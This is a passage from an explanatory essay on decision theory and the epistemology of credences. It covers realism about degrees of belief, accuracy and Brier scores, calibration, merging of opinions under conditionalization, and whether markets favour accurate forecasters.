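Maurice, whose degrees of belief run from 1 to 10, has the same preferences as Leonard, who has coherent credences. Maurice is a counterexample to Representation Accuracy only if his beliefs really differ from Leonard's.

Hájek treats them as different because Maurice's numbers break the addition law. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* replies that the law applies to the numbers we use to represent beliefs, not to the beliefs themselves. Similarly, we could measure length on a scale where a plank of *m* metres has the value 10ᵐ. Two one-metre planks laid end to end would then measure 10 × 10 = 100, so we would multiply the values instead of adding them, but the planks would be unchanged.

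Zynda's own solution, weak realism, is that only the features shared by every description of an agent's preferences are real. He concluded that these features are purely ordinal, so the agent considers one event more likely than another, but there is no fact about how much more likely. Stefánsson (2016) similarly argues that comparative beliefs are psychologically real and numerical degrees of belief are not. On this view, the basic requirement on beliefs is that the comparisons cohere.

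Meacham and Weisberg object that we need the sizes of the gaps between degrees of belief. You would quickly choose to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien. You would take longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your degrees of belief in those two claims are closer together. It is also hard to say what it means for one person to be more confident of something than another. Stefánsson has offered an explanation in terms of comparative beliefs, but Elliott argues in *What Is 'Real' in Interpersonal Comparisons of Confidence* (2022) that it fails.

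Comparisons can sometimes determine the sizes of the gaps. When an agent compared rain with 1,024 equally likely sequences of coin tosses, the comparisons fixed its probability of rain almost exactly. But *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* argues that an agent's degree of confidence can also depend on how it trades confidence against utility. In the three-horse race, two sets of probabilities fitted the same comparisons, one giving horse A 0.40 and the other 0.45. If money has linear utility, a bet that pays $100 if horse A wins is worth $40 on the first set and $45 on the second. Offered either the bet or a certain $42, an agent with the first set would take the $42, while an agent with the second would take the bet. Their comparisons are identical, so those comparisons can't explain why they choose differently.

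*Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* proposes a test for when two descriptions attribute the same psychology to an agent. One fixed rule must convert each credence into its counterpart, another must convert each utility, and the conversions must preserve preferences for every permitted combination of credences and utilities. This view, structural realism, allows beliefs to have more structure than an ordering.

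Maurice passes the test because we can get his credences by multiplying each of Leonard's by 9 and adding 1, with the utilities unchanged, so the two men have the same beliefs. The husband whose wife was having an operation does not pass. On Savage's description, $100 has a utility of 100 whether she lives or dies. On the other description, it has a utility of 250 if she lives and 62.5 if she dies. No fixed rule can turn 100 into both numbers, so the two descriptions attribute different states of mind to him even though they imply all the same choices. For a structural realist, then, Maurice's case is consistent with Representation Accuracy, but the husband's is a counterexample.

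### A norm in place of the definition

Christensen rejects Representation Accuracy but tries to rescue the argument. Its conclusion is only about ideally rational agents, so the connection between beliefs and preferences has to hold only for them. He replaces the third premise with a norm called Informed Preference. Under this norm, an ideally rational agent would rather win a prize if B is true than win the same prize if A is true exactly when it is more confident of B than of A. Holmes's condition after the blow is then possible but irrational.

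The revised argument is that an agent's preferences ought to satisfy the axioms and ought to match its beliefs in this way, so its beliefs ought to be coherent. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this doesn't follow, because Informed Preference concerns only which events the agent considers more likely. If a probability function *p* satisfies it, so does any function that ranks events in the same order, such as 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which gives −1 to an impossible event, 0 to an event with probability 1/2 and 4 to one with probability 5/6.

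Structural realists might say that this is the same belief on an odd scale. But that doesn't help with the person whose degrees of belief were 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain, and whose fondness for long shots compensated for these low values. This person always prefers to bet on the event they consider more likely, and their preferences satisfy Savage's axioms. On the natural reading, their beliefs differ from credences of 0.6 and 0.4. So Informed Preference can support only the laws for comparisons, and Meacham and Weisberg think those laws are already more plausible than the axioms that would be used to defend them.

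The norm also needs an exception for the husband. He thinks his wife is four times as likely to die as to survive, but he will pay the same for a $1 bet on either outcome. This violates Informed Preference, although valuing money more if she lives is not obviously irrational. The norm is plausible only when the prize is worth the same whichever event happens.

### Measuring the beliefs of partly irrational agents

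Another approach infers beliefs from fewer preferences. Neth proves a theorem about agents that need not maximise expected utility. These agents may have Allais's preferences, choose plainly worse lotteries, or be unable to compare most options, such as a career as a doctor and one as a rock star.

Neth's axioms apply only to simple bets, which give a better prize if an event happens and a worse one if it doesn't. Some are familiar from Savage: P5, and versions of P4 and P6 for simple bets. The others are weaker than Savage's:

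- **Restricted Ordering:** the agent's ranking of bets with the same two prizes is complete and transitive.
- **Certain Prize:** the better prize for certain is at least as good as a bet that might give the worse one, and the bet is at least as good as the worse prize for certain.
- **Alternative Prize:** if the agent prefers betting on A to betting on B, it still does when both bets also pay if C happens, where C can't happen together with A or B. The reverse also holds.

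Given these axioms, exactly one probability function matches the agent's preferences between simple bets. We can find it by comparing events with equally likely cases, as we did with rain and the coin tosses.

We can then use these probabilities to give advice about more complicated choices. Suppose Ann prefers $1 if a red ball is drawn to $1 if a black one is drawn, so we infer that she thinks red is more likely. She is also offered two bets that both pay $2 for yellow, but one pays $1 for red and the other pays $1 for black. She may be confused enough to prefer the one that pays for black. We can tell her that, by her own judgment, the one that pays for red gives her a better chance of at least $1 and the same chance of $2.

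The theorem excludes people who make Ellsberg's choices, because those choices violate Alternative Prize. It also excludes people who enjoy gambling so much that they would rather risk a prize than have it for certain. Like Savage's theorem, it assigns the husband the wrong beliefs about his wife's operation. The theorem helps with agents that violate Savage's axioms, but we still need to assume that bets reveal beliefs.

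Neth allows either a realist or an interpretivist reading, but suggests that comparative beliefs are real and that we use preferences to measure them. On this view, numerical probabilities are only a convenient way to describe those comparative beliefs.

### Starting with beliefs

Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, starts with the probabilities and utilities an agent already has and uses them to work out what the agent ought to prefer. This reverses the usual order, in which preferences come first, but it is how most people apply expected utility in practice.

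We start with a weak principle, such as preferring an act that does better in every state. We then identify pairs of acts that the agent ought to be indifferent between. If the agent ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, it ought to prefer A to C.

For example, suppose an agent gives heads and tails equal probability:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Act A | $10 | $5 |
| Act B | $9 | $4 |
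| Act C | $4 | $9 |

Neither A nor C is better than the other in both states. But B and C offer the same prizes, swapped between two equally likely states, so it is natural to require the agent to be indifferent between them. A is better than B in both states, so the agent ought to prefer A to C.

Easwaran can then prove that the resulting preferences are consistent and transitive, which Savage has to assume. The approach also allows some acts to remain incomparable. It yields sensible advice for Jones, since what he ought to do with the whisky depends on what he actually believes and wants.

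The disadvantage is that we can no longer use preferences to show that credences should be coherent, or to explain what credences are. Easwaran points to James Joyce's argument that coherent credences are closer to the truth. This fits the view that beliefs should be judged by how well they match the facts, not by how useful they are for making choices.

### Looking inside the agent

These disagreements have practical consequences if we can inspect how an agent works. Suppose a computer program's choices satisfy Savage's axioms, and the theorem gives it a probability of 0.6 for rain. An engineer might open the program and find any of three things:

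- a long list of choices with an answer to each, and nothing that keeps track of the weather
- a variable that responds to evidence about rain and is now at 6.4, which the program uses to choose by Maurice's rule
- a similar variable, now at 0.9, in a program that maximises expected utility but values money six times as much when it is dry

All three programs make the same choices, but the views disagree about what they believe.

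| View | List of answers | Variable at 6.4 | Variable at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences define belief | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Only comparisons are real | No belief about rain | Rain is more likely than not | Rain is more likely than not |
| Only one numerical scale is correct | No credence | 6.4, which is incoherent | 0.9 |
| Structural realism | No credence | 0.6 | 0.9 |

If preferences define belief, the engineer learns how the program produces its choices but nothing new about what it believes. On the other views, inspection can show that the theorem's probability was wrong. Someone who thinks only comparative beliefs are real could distinguish the last two programs by how each compares the likelihood of rain with that of, for example, sequences of coin tosses.

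Neth's method would give 0.6 for all three programs, because it uses only their bets. A realist would treat that as a measurement that the engineer could correct. Under Easwaran's approach, one would start from the variable at 0.9 and the program's utilities, and check whether the program's choices follow from them. This approach would not apply to the list of answers, which contains no probabilities.

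For a realist, a number inside a program is a credence only if it does what beliefs do, such as responding to evidence and contributing to inferences and choices. It is not enough that a programmer has labelled it "probability of rain". Christensen's case for a single state of belief relies on people's fears, speech and bets tending to go together. But a program could have one variable that controls what it reports about the weather and another that controls its bets. If the two differed, the program might have no single credence in rain.

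## Why consistent beliefs need not be accurate

Even if the probabilities a representation theorem assigns to an agent really are its credences, they can be far from the truth, because neither the axioms on preferences nor the Dutch book theorems refer to what actually happens.

Three hypothetical agents forecast the weather on the same 100 days, 10 of which turn out wet. Each agent's credences stay the same from day to day. Agent A assigns 0.9 to rain and 0.1 to dry weather, agent B assigns 0.1 and 0.9, and agent C assigns 0.1 and 0.8. A and B are coherent, but C is not, because its credences add up to 0.9 rather than 1.

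We can measure accuracy with the Brier score, which the meteorologist George Brier proposed in 1950 for judging weather forecasts. A true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0, and the score used here is the sum of the squared differences between these values and the agent's credences. Lower scores are better. On a dry day, A scores

(0 − 0.9)² + (1 − 0.1)² = 1.62

| Agent | Credences (rain, dry) | Score on a wet day | Score on a dry day | Average over 100 days | Open to a Dutch book? |
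|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.46 | No |
| B | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 | No |
| C | (0.1, 0.8) | 1.45 | 0.05 | 0.19 | Yes |

A is coherent and C is not, yet A's average error is more than seven times as large.

Their bets follow the same pattern. A bookmaker can buy a $1 bet on rain and a $1 bet on dry weather from C for 90 cents in total. One of the bets always pays, so C loses 10 cents a day, or $10 over the period. A will pay 80 cents for a $1 bet on rain because it thinks the bet is worth 90 cents. If it buys one every day, it spends $80 and collects $10, so it loses $70. A's loss was not certain on any given day, because it would have gained 20 cents if it had rained. The bookmaker can take C's $10 without knowing anything about the weather, but to expect a profit from A, they need a better estimate than A's of how often it rains.

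### The proof

A short argument shows that Savage's axioms allow beliefs as false as A's, or worse:

1. Choose any probability function P that is finitely additive and endlessly divisible, and any bounded utility function *u* that doesn't give every outcome the same value.
2. Rank all acts by their expected utility under P and *u*.
3. By the converse of Savage's theorem, this ranking satisfies all seven axioms.
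4. None of these steps depends on which state obtains, so P can be as far from the truth as we like.

If we then apply Savage's theorem to this ranking, with its usual assumption of state-independent utility, we get back the false probabilities we started with.

P4, the axiom that an agent's choice of event to bet on doesn't depend on the prize, shows why the actual state makes no difference. For bets on events F and G with a better prize *x* and a worse prize *y*, the difference in expected utility is

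[*u*(*x*) − *u*(*y*)] × [P(F) − P(G)]

The first factor is positive for any such pair of prizes, so changing the prizes can't reverse the ranking. This is true whether or not P(F) is close to the frequency of F.

We can construct A by letting P give rain a probability of 0.9 on each day, independently of the other days, and adding an endless series of coin tosses to make P endlessly divisible. Replacing 0.9 with 0.1 gives B. Both agents satisfy every axiom, and whether they do so depends only on their preferences. Their accuracy also depends on the weather. If it had rained on 90 of the days instead of 10, A would have scored 0.18 and B 1.46.

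The axioms exclude some probability functions, but not for being inaccurate. Under P6, every single state has probability 0, so an agent that was certain which state is actual would violate P6 even though its beliefs would be perfectly accurate.

The converse Dutch book theorem has the same limitation, because its proof uses the agent's own probabilities to calculate the bets' expected value. The theorem guarantees only that the agent doesn't lose in at least one state, and for A's daily bet that state is rain.

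### What coherence does guarantee

A coherent agent has credence 1 in logical truths such as "it will rain or it won't", and is never more confident of a claim than of something that follows from it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives the example of someone who is more confident that George Eliot wrote more than six novels than that she wrote more than five. A coherent agent can't make this mistake, but it can have any credence in either claim, as long as it is at least as confident that she wrote more than five as that she wrote more than six.

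Coherence also has a direct benefit for accuracy. If C changes its credences from (0.1, 0.8) to (0.15, 0.85), its score falls from 1.45 to 1.445 on wet days and from 0.05 to 0.045 on dry days. The new credences are more accurate whatever the weather, so they "accuracy-dominate" the old ones.

The graph that de Finetti used for Dutch books shows why this works. C's point is off the line of coherent credences, and the nearest point on the line is (0.15, 0.85). The Brier score is the squared distance from an agent's point to the point for that day's weather, which is (1, 0) if it is wet and (0, 1) if it is dry. The path from C's point to the nearest coherent one meets the line at a right angle, so by Pythagoras's theorem, in either kind of weather,

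C's score = score of the nearest coherent point + 0.05² + 0.05²

Moving to the line therefore lowers the penalty by 0.005 every day. De Finetti proved that the same method improves any incoherent credences, however many propositions they cover.

He and Savage applied this result to a game in which a miser gets a dollar for stating some numbers and then pays a penalty based on their squared errors, so stating incoherent numbers would waste money. Joyce (1998), in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*, turned this into an argument about belief itself. Critics of Dutch book arguments, such as Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara, had objected that a sure loss of money has no bearing on whether someone's beliefs are true. Easwaran has a similar doubt about arguments from inconsistent preferences. Joyce's agents care about accuracy instead of money, which means they want high credences in truths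 and low credences in falsehoods. If other credences would be more accurate in every state, such an agent has a reason to give up its own that has nothing to do with betting.

#### Choosing a measure of accuracy

The argument depends on how we measure accuracy. Suppose we add up the absolute differences between credences and truth values, without squaring them. C and the credences (0.15, 0.85) then both have an error of 1.7 on wet days and 0.3 on dry days. On this measure, the wet-day and dry-day errors of any pair of credences add up to 2, so no pair can dominate another.

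Joyce therefore proposed six conditions that any reasonable measure of accuracy should meet, and proved that under every such measure, each incoherent set of credences is dominated by some coherent set. One condition is that moving a credence closer to the truth always improves accuracy if the others stay the same. Another is that if two different sets of credences are equally accurate, the point halfway between them must be more accurate than either. Adding up unsquared differences violates this second condition, because on a wet day (0.1, 0.8), (0.2, 0.9) and their midpoint all have an error of 1.7.

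More recent versions by Richard Pettigrew and others require a measure to be strictly proper, meaning that every coherent agent expects its own credences to score better than any alternative. Unsquared differences also fail this test. An agent with a credence of 0.9 in rain expects an error of 0.18 on that proposition if it keeps that credence, but only 0.1 if it switches to a credence of 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if a measure of inaccuracy is continuous and strictly proper, then for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set dominates it, and nothing dominates a coherent set. Joyce's 1998 theorem proved only the first half of this result. The argument needs the second half to give a reason to be coherent, just as the Dutch book argument needs the converse Dutch book theorem.

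Even so, someone might value beliefs for something besides accuracy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* points out that both sides can accept that if accuracy is the only basic source of value in credences, then credences should be coherent.

#### Why this doesn't help agent A

A's credences are already on the line, so no alternative is more accurate in both kinds of weather. If A adopted B's credences, its score would fall from 1.62 to 0.02 on dry days but rise from 0.02 to 1.62 on wet days. A would be much more accurate over these 100 days, because 90 of them are dry. But dominance depends on the scores in each state, regardless of how often that state occurs.

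A would also think that the change was a mistake. By its own credences, its expected score is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

and B's is 1.46, which is the reverse of what happens. Because the Brier score is strictly proper, every coherent agent expects its own credences to be the most accurate ones available, however wrong they are.

Credences that dominate others don't always fit the evidence better, either. B has a slightly better average score than C but doesn't dominate it, because C is more accurate on wet days. All the credences that dominate C's give rain a probability above 0.1, which is further from the actual frequency.

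Easwaran and Branden Fitelson base an objection on a similar case. Suppose someone knows that a trick coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has credences of 0.7 in heads and 0.6 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are (0.55, 0.45), and every pair that dominates theirs gives heads some credence other than 0.7. The natural correction, (0.7, 0.3), would be less accurate if the coin landed tails, with an inaccuracy score of 0.98 instead of 0.65. This person seems to have a good reason to reject every dominating alternative, so the existence of such alternatives may not show that the person is irrational. Joyce and Pettigrew have replied that considerations of accuracy can justify the rules about evidence too, but Meacham questions whether accuracy alone can do this.

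In some odd cases, an incoherent agent is certain to be more accurate than a coherent one. Suppose a mind-reader controls whether a proposition is true. If your credences in the proposition and its negation are (0.8, 0.1), the mind-reader makes it true. Otherwise, they make it false if your credence in it is above 0.5, and true if it isn't. The credences (0.8, 0.1) then have a total squared error of 0.05, while any coherent credences have at least 0.5. Joyce and Pettigrew accept that the dominance argument doesn't apply when an agent's beliefs influence the facts in this way.

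To criticise A, we need a premise about the world. Suppose A's evidence shows that the chance of rain is somewhere between 0.05 and 0.3. If A changed its credences to (0.3, 0.7), its expected score would fall from 1.54 to 0.22 if the chance is 0.05, from 1.14 to 0.42 if it is 0.3, and also for every chance in between. Pettigrew uses such comparisons to argue that credences should fit the possible chances. *The Mathematics of Dutch Book Arguments* gives a version for bets, in which an agent whose credences don't fit will pay more for some set of bets than the set's expected value under any of the possible chances. Both arguments rely on the premise that rational agents should defer to chances. Neither applies to A if its evidence leaves open a 0.9 chance of rain.

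### Accuracy, calibration and evidence

An agent is well calibrated if the events it assigns a given probability happen with about that frequency. B is perfectly calibrated, because it gives rain a 10% probability every day and it rains on 10 of the 100 days. But B's forecasts don't help predict which days will be wet.

A fourth agent, D, gives rain a probability of 0.8 on the 10 wet days and 0.05 on the 90 dry days. D is not perfectly calibrated, because it rains on all of the days D gives 0.8 and none of the days it gives 0.05. But D's average Brier score is 0.0125, compared with 0.18 for B.

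Bas van Fraassen and Abner Shimony tried to argue for coherence from calibration. Joyce objects that trying to be calibrated can mean ignoring evidence. Suppose someone has strong evidence for two propositions and gives each a credence of 0.9, and gives two others 0.5. They then learn that exactly two of the four are true. The sensible response is to become much less confident of the second pair. But they could guarantee perfect calibration by lowering their credences in the first pair to 0.5, because all four credences would then be 0.5 and half of the propositions are true.

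Whether a credence is reasonable given the evidence is separate from whether it is accurate or calibrated. Suppose that it used to rain on nine days out of ten at this time of year, and then the climate suddenly changed. On the first morning, A's credence of 0.9 was reasonable but inaccurate. If B had drawn 0.1 from a hat, its credence would have been calibrated, and accurate on most days, but unreasonable. Joyce deliberately leaves justification out of his measure of accuracy, just as the truth of an ordinary belief doesn't depend on how the believer arrived at it.

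By the hundredth morning, A has seen about 90 dry days, so a credence of 0.9 in rain is hard to defend, but A still satisfies all of Savage's axioms.

### Are Savage's axioms a standard of rational belief?

Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2004) argue in *Rationality of Belief* that satisfying Savage's axioms is neither sufficient nor necessary for having rational beliefs, although economists often treat it as sufficient.

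To show that the axioms aren't sufficient for rationality, they give the example of a graduate student who is certain that he is one of the best economists in the world. He may satisfy all of the axioms, but he is delusional. When he fails his exams, he updates by conditionalization, which leaves a probability of 1 unchanged whatever the evidence, so he concludes that his professors aren't clever enough to appreciate his ideas.

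Economists don't usually judge whether people's tastes are rational, and they have treated beliefs the same way. Gilboa and colleagues think this is a mistake. It is irrational to believe that smoking has no effect on health, even though it isn't irrational to like the smell of tobacco.

Gilboa and colleagues argue against necessity on the grounds that an agent sometimes has too little evidence to justify any particular probability. Suppose you have tossed your own coin 1,000 times and got 500 heads, and a stranger then shows you a coin you know nothing about. It is natural to give heads a probability of 0.5 for each coin, but only the first figure is based on evidence. For the stranger's coin, you can at least appeal to the symmetry between heads and tails. There is no such symmetry between war and peace, so a Martian who knew nothing about Earth would have no good reason to give war a probability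 of 50%. They think it would be more rational for the Martian to admit ignorance.

A common defence of completeness is that people have to choose something, and whatever they choose counts as what they prefer. Gilboa and colleagues reply that having to choose does not guarantee that people have a reason for their choice. Transitivity and the sure-thing principle can help someone work out a new preference from existing ones, whereas completeness only requires them to have a preference, without helping them decide which.

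Subjective Bayesians, who hold that any coherent credences are permissible before the evidence comes in, can answer both arguments. On sufficiency, they can say that coherence was never meant to guarantee good judgement. The statistician Joseph Kadane calls coherence "a very mild set of constraints" in a comment printed with Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. He gives the example of a coherent person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and stay dry on every even-numbered one. Kadane expects this person will soon see something they thought had no chance of happening, but he bases that prediction on his own beliefs about the weather.

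On necessity, they can reply that the two coins do differ in the agent's full probability function, even though the next toss has the same probability for both. Suppose you begin by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After *r* heads in *n* tosses, your probability of heads on the next toss should then be

(*r* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, your probability of another head rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, for the stranger's coin, but only to 511/1,012, or about 0.505, for your own. The amount of evidence behind a probability therefore affects how much new evidence changes it.

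This is a good answer about the coins, but it needs a starting assumption about their biases, and Gilboa and colleagues can ask what justifies that assumption. Any evidence for it would have to belong to a still larger set of states, which would need its own probabilities. Subjective Bayesians answer that the starting assumption needs no justification beyond coherence. This position is consistent, but it makes "rational" much weaker praise than it sounds, since the word also applies to the deluded student and agent A.

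### Why a coherent agent expects to be calibrated

A does not regard itself as a bad forecaster. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that any coherent agent that learns each day's outcome before making its next forecast must be certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run. If it gives rain a 30% chance on infinitely many days, it must be certain that the proportion of those days with rain will approach 30%. The same applies to any other infinite selection of days, such as Mondays or days after rain, as long as the agent knows the day before whether each day is included.

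If a wet day counts as 1 and a dry day as 0, the agent's credence in rain is its expected value for the day, given everything it has seen so far. The agent therefore assigns each day's error, the outcome minus the forecast, an expected value of zero, so it expects its errors to cancel out. The variance of each day's error is at most 1/4, so the variance of the average error over *n* days is at most 1/(4*n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Dawid's full proof uses a stronger version of this reasoning to show that the agent must give calibration a probability of 1.

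At the start, A expects about 90 wet days, give or take 3, and gives 10 or fewer a probability of less than 1 in 10⁷⁷. When there are 10 or fewer anyway, A conditionalizes on the whole record and still gives rain a probability of 0.9 on the next day. We constructed A to treat the days as independent, so past weather doesn't change its forecasts. In Dawid's words, such a forecaster must "completely discount the possibility that he might be miscalibrated".

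Dawid points out that A would be incoherent if it lowered its forecast after noticing that it rains on only 10% of the days to which it gives a 90% chance of rain. A already knew this record when it arrived at 0.9, so it would be giving the same event two different probabilities on the same evidence. An agent with different initial probabilities, such as those in the coin example, could have learned from the record coherently, but coherence doesn't require an agent to begin with probabilities like those.

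Dawid found his own theorem troubling because it requires a coherent forecaster to give zero probability to being miscalibrated. Real forecasters are often miscalibrated, and a sensible one should admit that they might be. He concluded that a forecaster with a bad enough record should revise or replace their probabilities, even though doing so is incoherent.

Kadane saw less of a problem, since no finite record can prove that a forecaster will be miscalibrated in the infinite long run. A forecaster with a full probability function has also already decided how to respond to every possible record, so seeing one of them is no reason to respond differently. But Kadane added that no human being could do this. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event. It proposes a definition under which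 every coherent agent is well calibrated, so calibration in that sense can't distinguish A from B.

The theorem depends on feedback. Suppose an agent has to make all 100 forecasts on the first day. It thinks the season is equally likely to be wet, with a 90% chance of rain each day, or mixed, with a 50% chance. Its credence in rain is 0.7 for every day, but it expects rain on about 90 days or about 50, so it is almost certain that it will be miscalibrated. More generally, *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) states that if the order of events makes no difference to an agent without feedback, the agent expects to be calibrated only if it regards the events as independent.

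Dawid left open whether a coherent agent could be calibrated no matter what happens, and Oakes (1985) proved that none can. To see the difficulty, suppose it rains on exactly those days when an agent's credence in rain is below 0.5. The agent's forecasts will be miscalibrated however it makes them, because it will rain every time the agent thinks rain is unlikely and never otherwise.

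## What does make an agent's beliefs accurate

Savage's axioms allow an agent to be badly wrong, so accurate beliefs have to come from something else. Evidence can correct an agent that starts out able to learn from it. Competition can take money away from agents whose forecasts are worse than their rivals'. If an agent reliably succeeds at difficult tasks, its choices must in some way reflect how the world works. All three depend on facts about the world.

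### Learning from shared evidence

Conditionalization is an assumption beyond Savage's axioms, as Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues note in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*. Savage used it in *The Foundations of Statistics* to answer the charge that his theory made science too subjective. Suppose several agents consider the same finite list of hypotheses, one of which is true, and none of them gives any hypothesis a probability of 0 or 1. They all conditionalize on the results of the same series of independent trials, and each hypothesis implies different chances for those results. As the trials continue, the probability approaches 1 that every agent will be nearly certain of the true hypothesis, so the agents also come to agree.

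For example, suppose the chance of rain is either 0.9 every day (the wet hypothesis) or 0.1 every day (the dry hypothesis). One forecaster gives the wet hypothesis a probability of 0.99, and another gives it 0.2, so their credences in rain tomorrow are about 0.89 and 0.26. A dry day is nine times as likely on the dry hypothesis, so each dry day divides a forecaster's odds on the wet hypothesis by 9. After five dry days, the first forecaster's odds have fallen from 99 to about 0.0017, and both forecasters have a credence of about 0.10 in rain the next day. Agent A in the last section also conditionalized, but it never learned because it had ruled out every chance of rain except 0.9 from the start.

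David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result about agreement in *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962). It covers trials that influence each other, but requires probabilities that obey the addition law for infinitely many events. Suppose one agent gives a positive probability to every event that a second agent gives a positive probability. The second agent must then be certain that the largest difference between their probabilities for future events will shrink to zero as they see more of the same data.

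We can replace the second agent's probabilities in the theorem with the actual chances. If the first agent gives a positive probability to everything that has a positive chance of happening, its predictions will approach the actual chances, except in cases with no chance of happening. Whether an agent meets this condition depends on the actual chances as well as its beliefs.

Two agents who see the same evidence can nearly agree about the next observation and still disagree about other future events. QuantEcon's online lecture *Merging of Opinions* simulates two agents watching a coin that has a 0.65 chance of heads. Their initial probabilities of heads are 1/9 and 8/9, and after 600 tosses, about 64% of which are heads, they are 0.635 and 0.647. But the largest difference between their probabilities for any future event has fallen only from 0.99 to 0.23, because some events, such as more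 than 64% of all future tosses landing heads, depend on small differences in the coin's bias.

Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover this coin. The proportion of heads approaches exactly 0.65 with chance 1, but both agents give this event a probability of 0 because they spread their probability over every possible bias. The lecture uses a different theorem, for trials with a fixed chance, to show that the two agents still converge.

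#### What the prior has to include

An agent's prior is its probability function before it sees the evidence. In 1963, David Freedman worked out which priors lead to the truth for independent trials with fixed chances and finitely many possible outcomes. As summarised in *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013), the agent's probabilities have a chance of 1 of concentrating around the true bias if and only if the prior gives a positive probability to every interval around that bias, however narrow. The prior may still give the exact value a probability of 0.

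The table compares two agents watching a coin with a 0.65 chance of heads. One treats every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The other is certain that the coin doesn't favour heads, and treats every bias from 0 to 0.5 as equally likely. Both are coherent and conditionalize.

| Biases the agent considers possible | Probability of heads before any tosses | After 65 heads in 100 tosses | After 650 heads in 1,000 tosses |
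|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.647 | 0.650 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.486 | 0.498 |

The second agent gets as close to the truth as its prior allows. If everyone watching the coin had ruled out biases above 0.5, they would all wrongly come to agree that the coin was fair. Agreement between agents who have seen the same evidence is therefore a sign of accuracy only if at least some of them initially considered the truth possible.

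Freedman showed that when a process has infinitely many possible outcomes, an agent can give positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true hypothesis, see ordinary data, and still become more and more certain of a particular false hypothesis. Some priors avoid this, but Savage's axioms don't require an agent to have one.

The evidence also has to be relevant to the question. In an example of Belot's, someone hears the results of a series of coin tosses and has to work out both the coin's bias and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. The results will reveal the bias but not the type of coin, however many tosses there are.

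### Belot's objection

Belot thinks the convergence theorems are an embarrassment for the view that rational agents have coherent credences, because they imply that a coherent agent must be certain it will succeed even at tasks that seem designed to make it fail.

Suppose an agent sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats the same block of digits forever. The agent succeeds if its credence that the sequence is periodic eventually stays on the correct side of 1/2. Any finite string of digits could begin a periodic sequence or a non-periodic one, so whatever an open-minded agent has seen, some further digits would bring that credence to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below 1/2.

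Someone who knew the agent's prior could therefore choose digits that raised its credence, then digits that lowered it, and alternate forever, so that the agent never settled on an answer. Belot proves that sequences with this effect are "typical" in a standard topological sense, meaning that the rest form a negligibly small set. But the agent assigns a combined probability of 0 to all the sequences on which it fails.

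Less open-minded agents avoid endless changes of mind, but every prior fails on infinitely many sequences, and every agent is certain that it won't see a sequence on which its own prior fails. Belot objects that it would be reasonable to adopt a method as the best available and still think there was some chance it would fail, which a coherent agent can't think about its own method.

Cisewski and colleagues reply that topological size is a poor guide to what a modest agent should take seriously. If we toss a fair coin forever, the proportion of heads approaches 1/2 with probability 1. But the sequences where this happens form a negligible set in Belot's topological sense, so anyone who believed that an ordinary coin was fair would count as immodest under the standard they attribute to Belot. A stricter version of the standard would require an agent to be certain that the proportion of heads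 will keep swinging between values near 0 and values near 1. They suggest instead calling agents modest if new evidence can resolve their disagreements.

This is a good reply to the claim that failure is typical, but it leaves the agent certain of its own success. *Bayesian humility* (Elga 2015) answers the objection to that certainty. Belot's argument relies on the addition law for infinitely many events, and an agent that rejects this law can doubt that its opinions will converge to the truth. Savage's axioms require the law only for finitely many events, so they allow this doubt. However, such an agent loses the general guarantee of convergence, even by its own standards.

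On either view, the agent's certainty or doubt about converging is itself a belief, and whether the agent does converge depends on which sequence it sees.

### Losing money to better forecasters

Economists have long argued that markets favour people with accurate beliefs, because those people take money from everyone else. Unlike the threat of a Dutch book, this pressure also affects coherent agents.

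Suppose two traders bet against each other on every toss of a coin that has a 0.65 chance of heads. One has a credence of 0.6 in heads and the other has 0.5. Before each toss, both traders divide all their money between heads and tails in proportion to their credences, which is the best policy for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. After the toss, they split all the money bet in proportion to how much each had put on the winning side.

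When the coin lands heads, the first trader's wealth relative to the second's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. When it lands tails, it is multiplied by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If they start with equal amounts and 65 of the first 100 tosses land heads, the first trader ends up with

1.2⁶⁵ × 0.8³⁵ ≈ 57

times as much as the second.

Conditionalization updates the probabilities of hypotheses by the same arithmetic that updates the traders' shares of the money, and it has the same limitation. The market's odds are an average of the traders' credences, weighted by wealth, so they approach 0.6 and not 0.65. The most accurate trader gains wealth, but the market can't settle on a belief that no trader holds. If the coin had been fair, the second trader would have ended up with nearly all the money.

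Alvaro Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents Able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved a much more general version. In his model, traders live forever, are equally patient, and trade in a complete market, where they can trade on every relevant event. Whatever their attitudes to risk, traders whose predictions eventually become accurate drive out those whose predictions remain inaccurate.

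Lawrence Blume and David Easley (2006) showed in *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* that in a complete market with limited total resources, only beliefs and patience determine who survives, so enough patience can make up for worse beliefs. If the more accurate trader in the example spends 6% of their wealth after each toss and the other spends 1%, the more accurate trader has about a third as much money as the other after the same 100 tosses.

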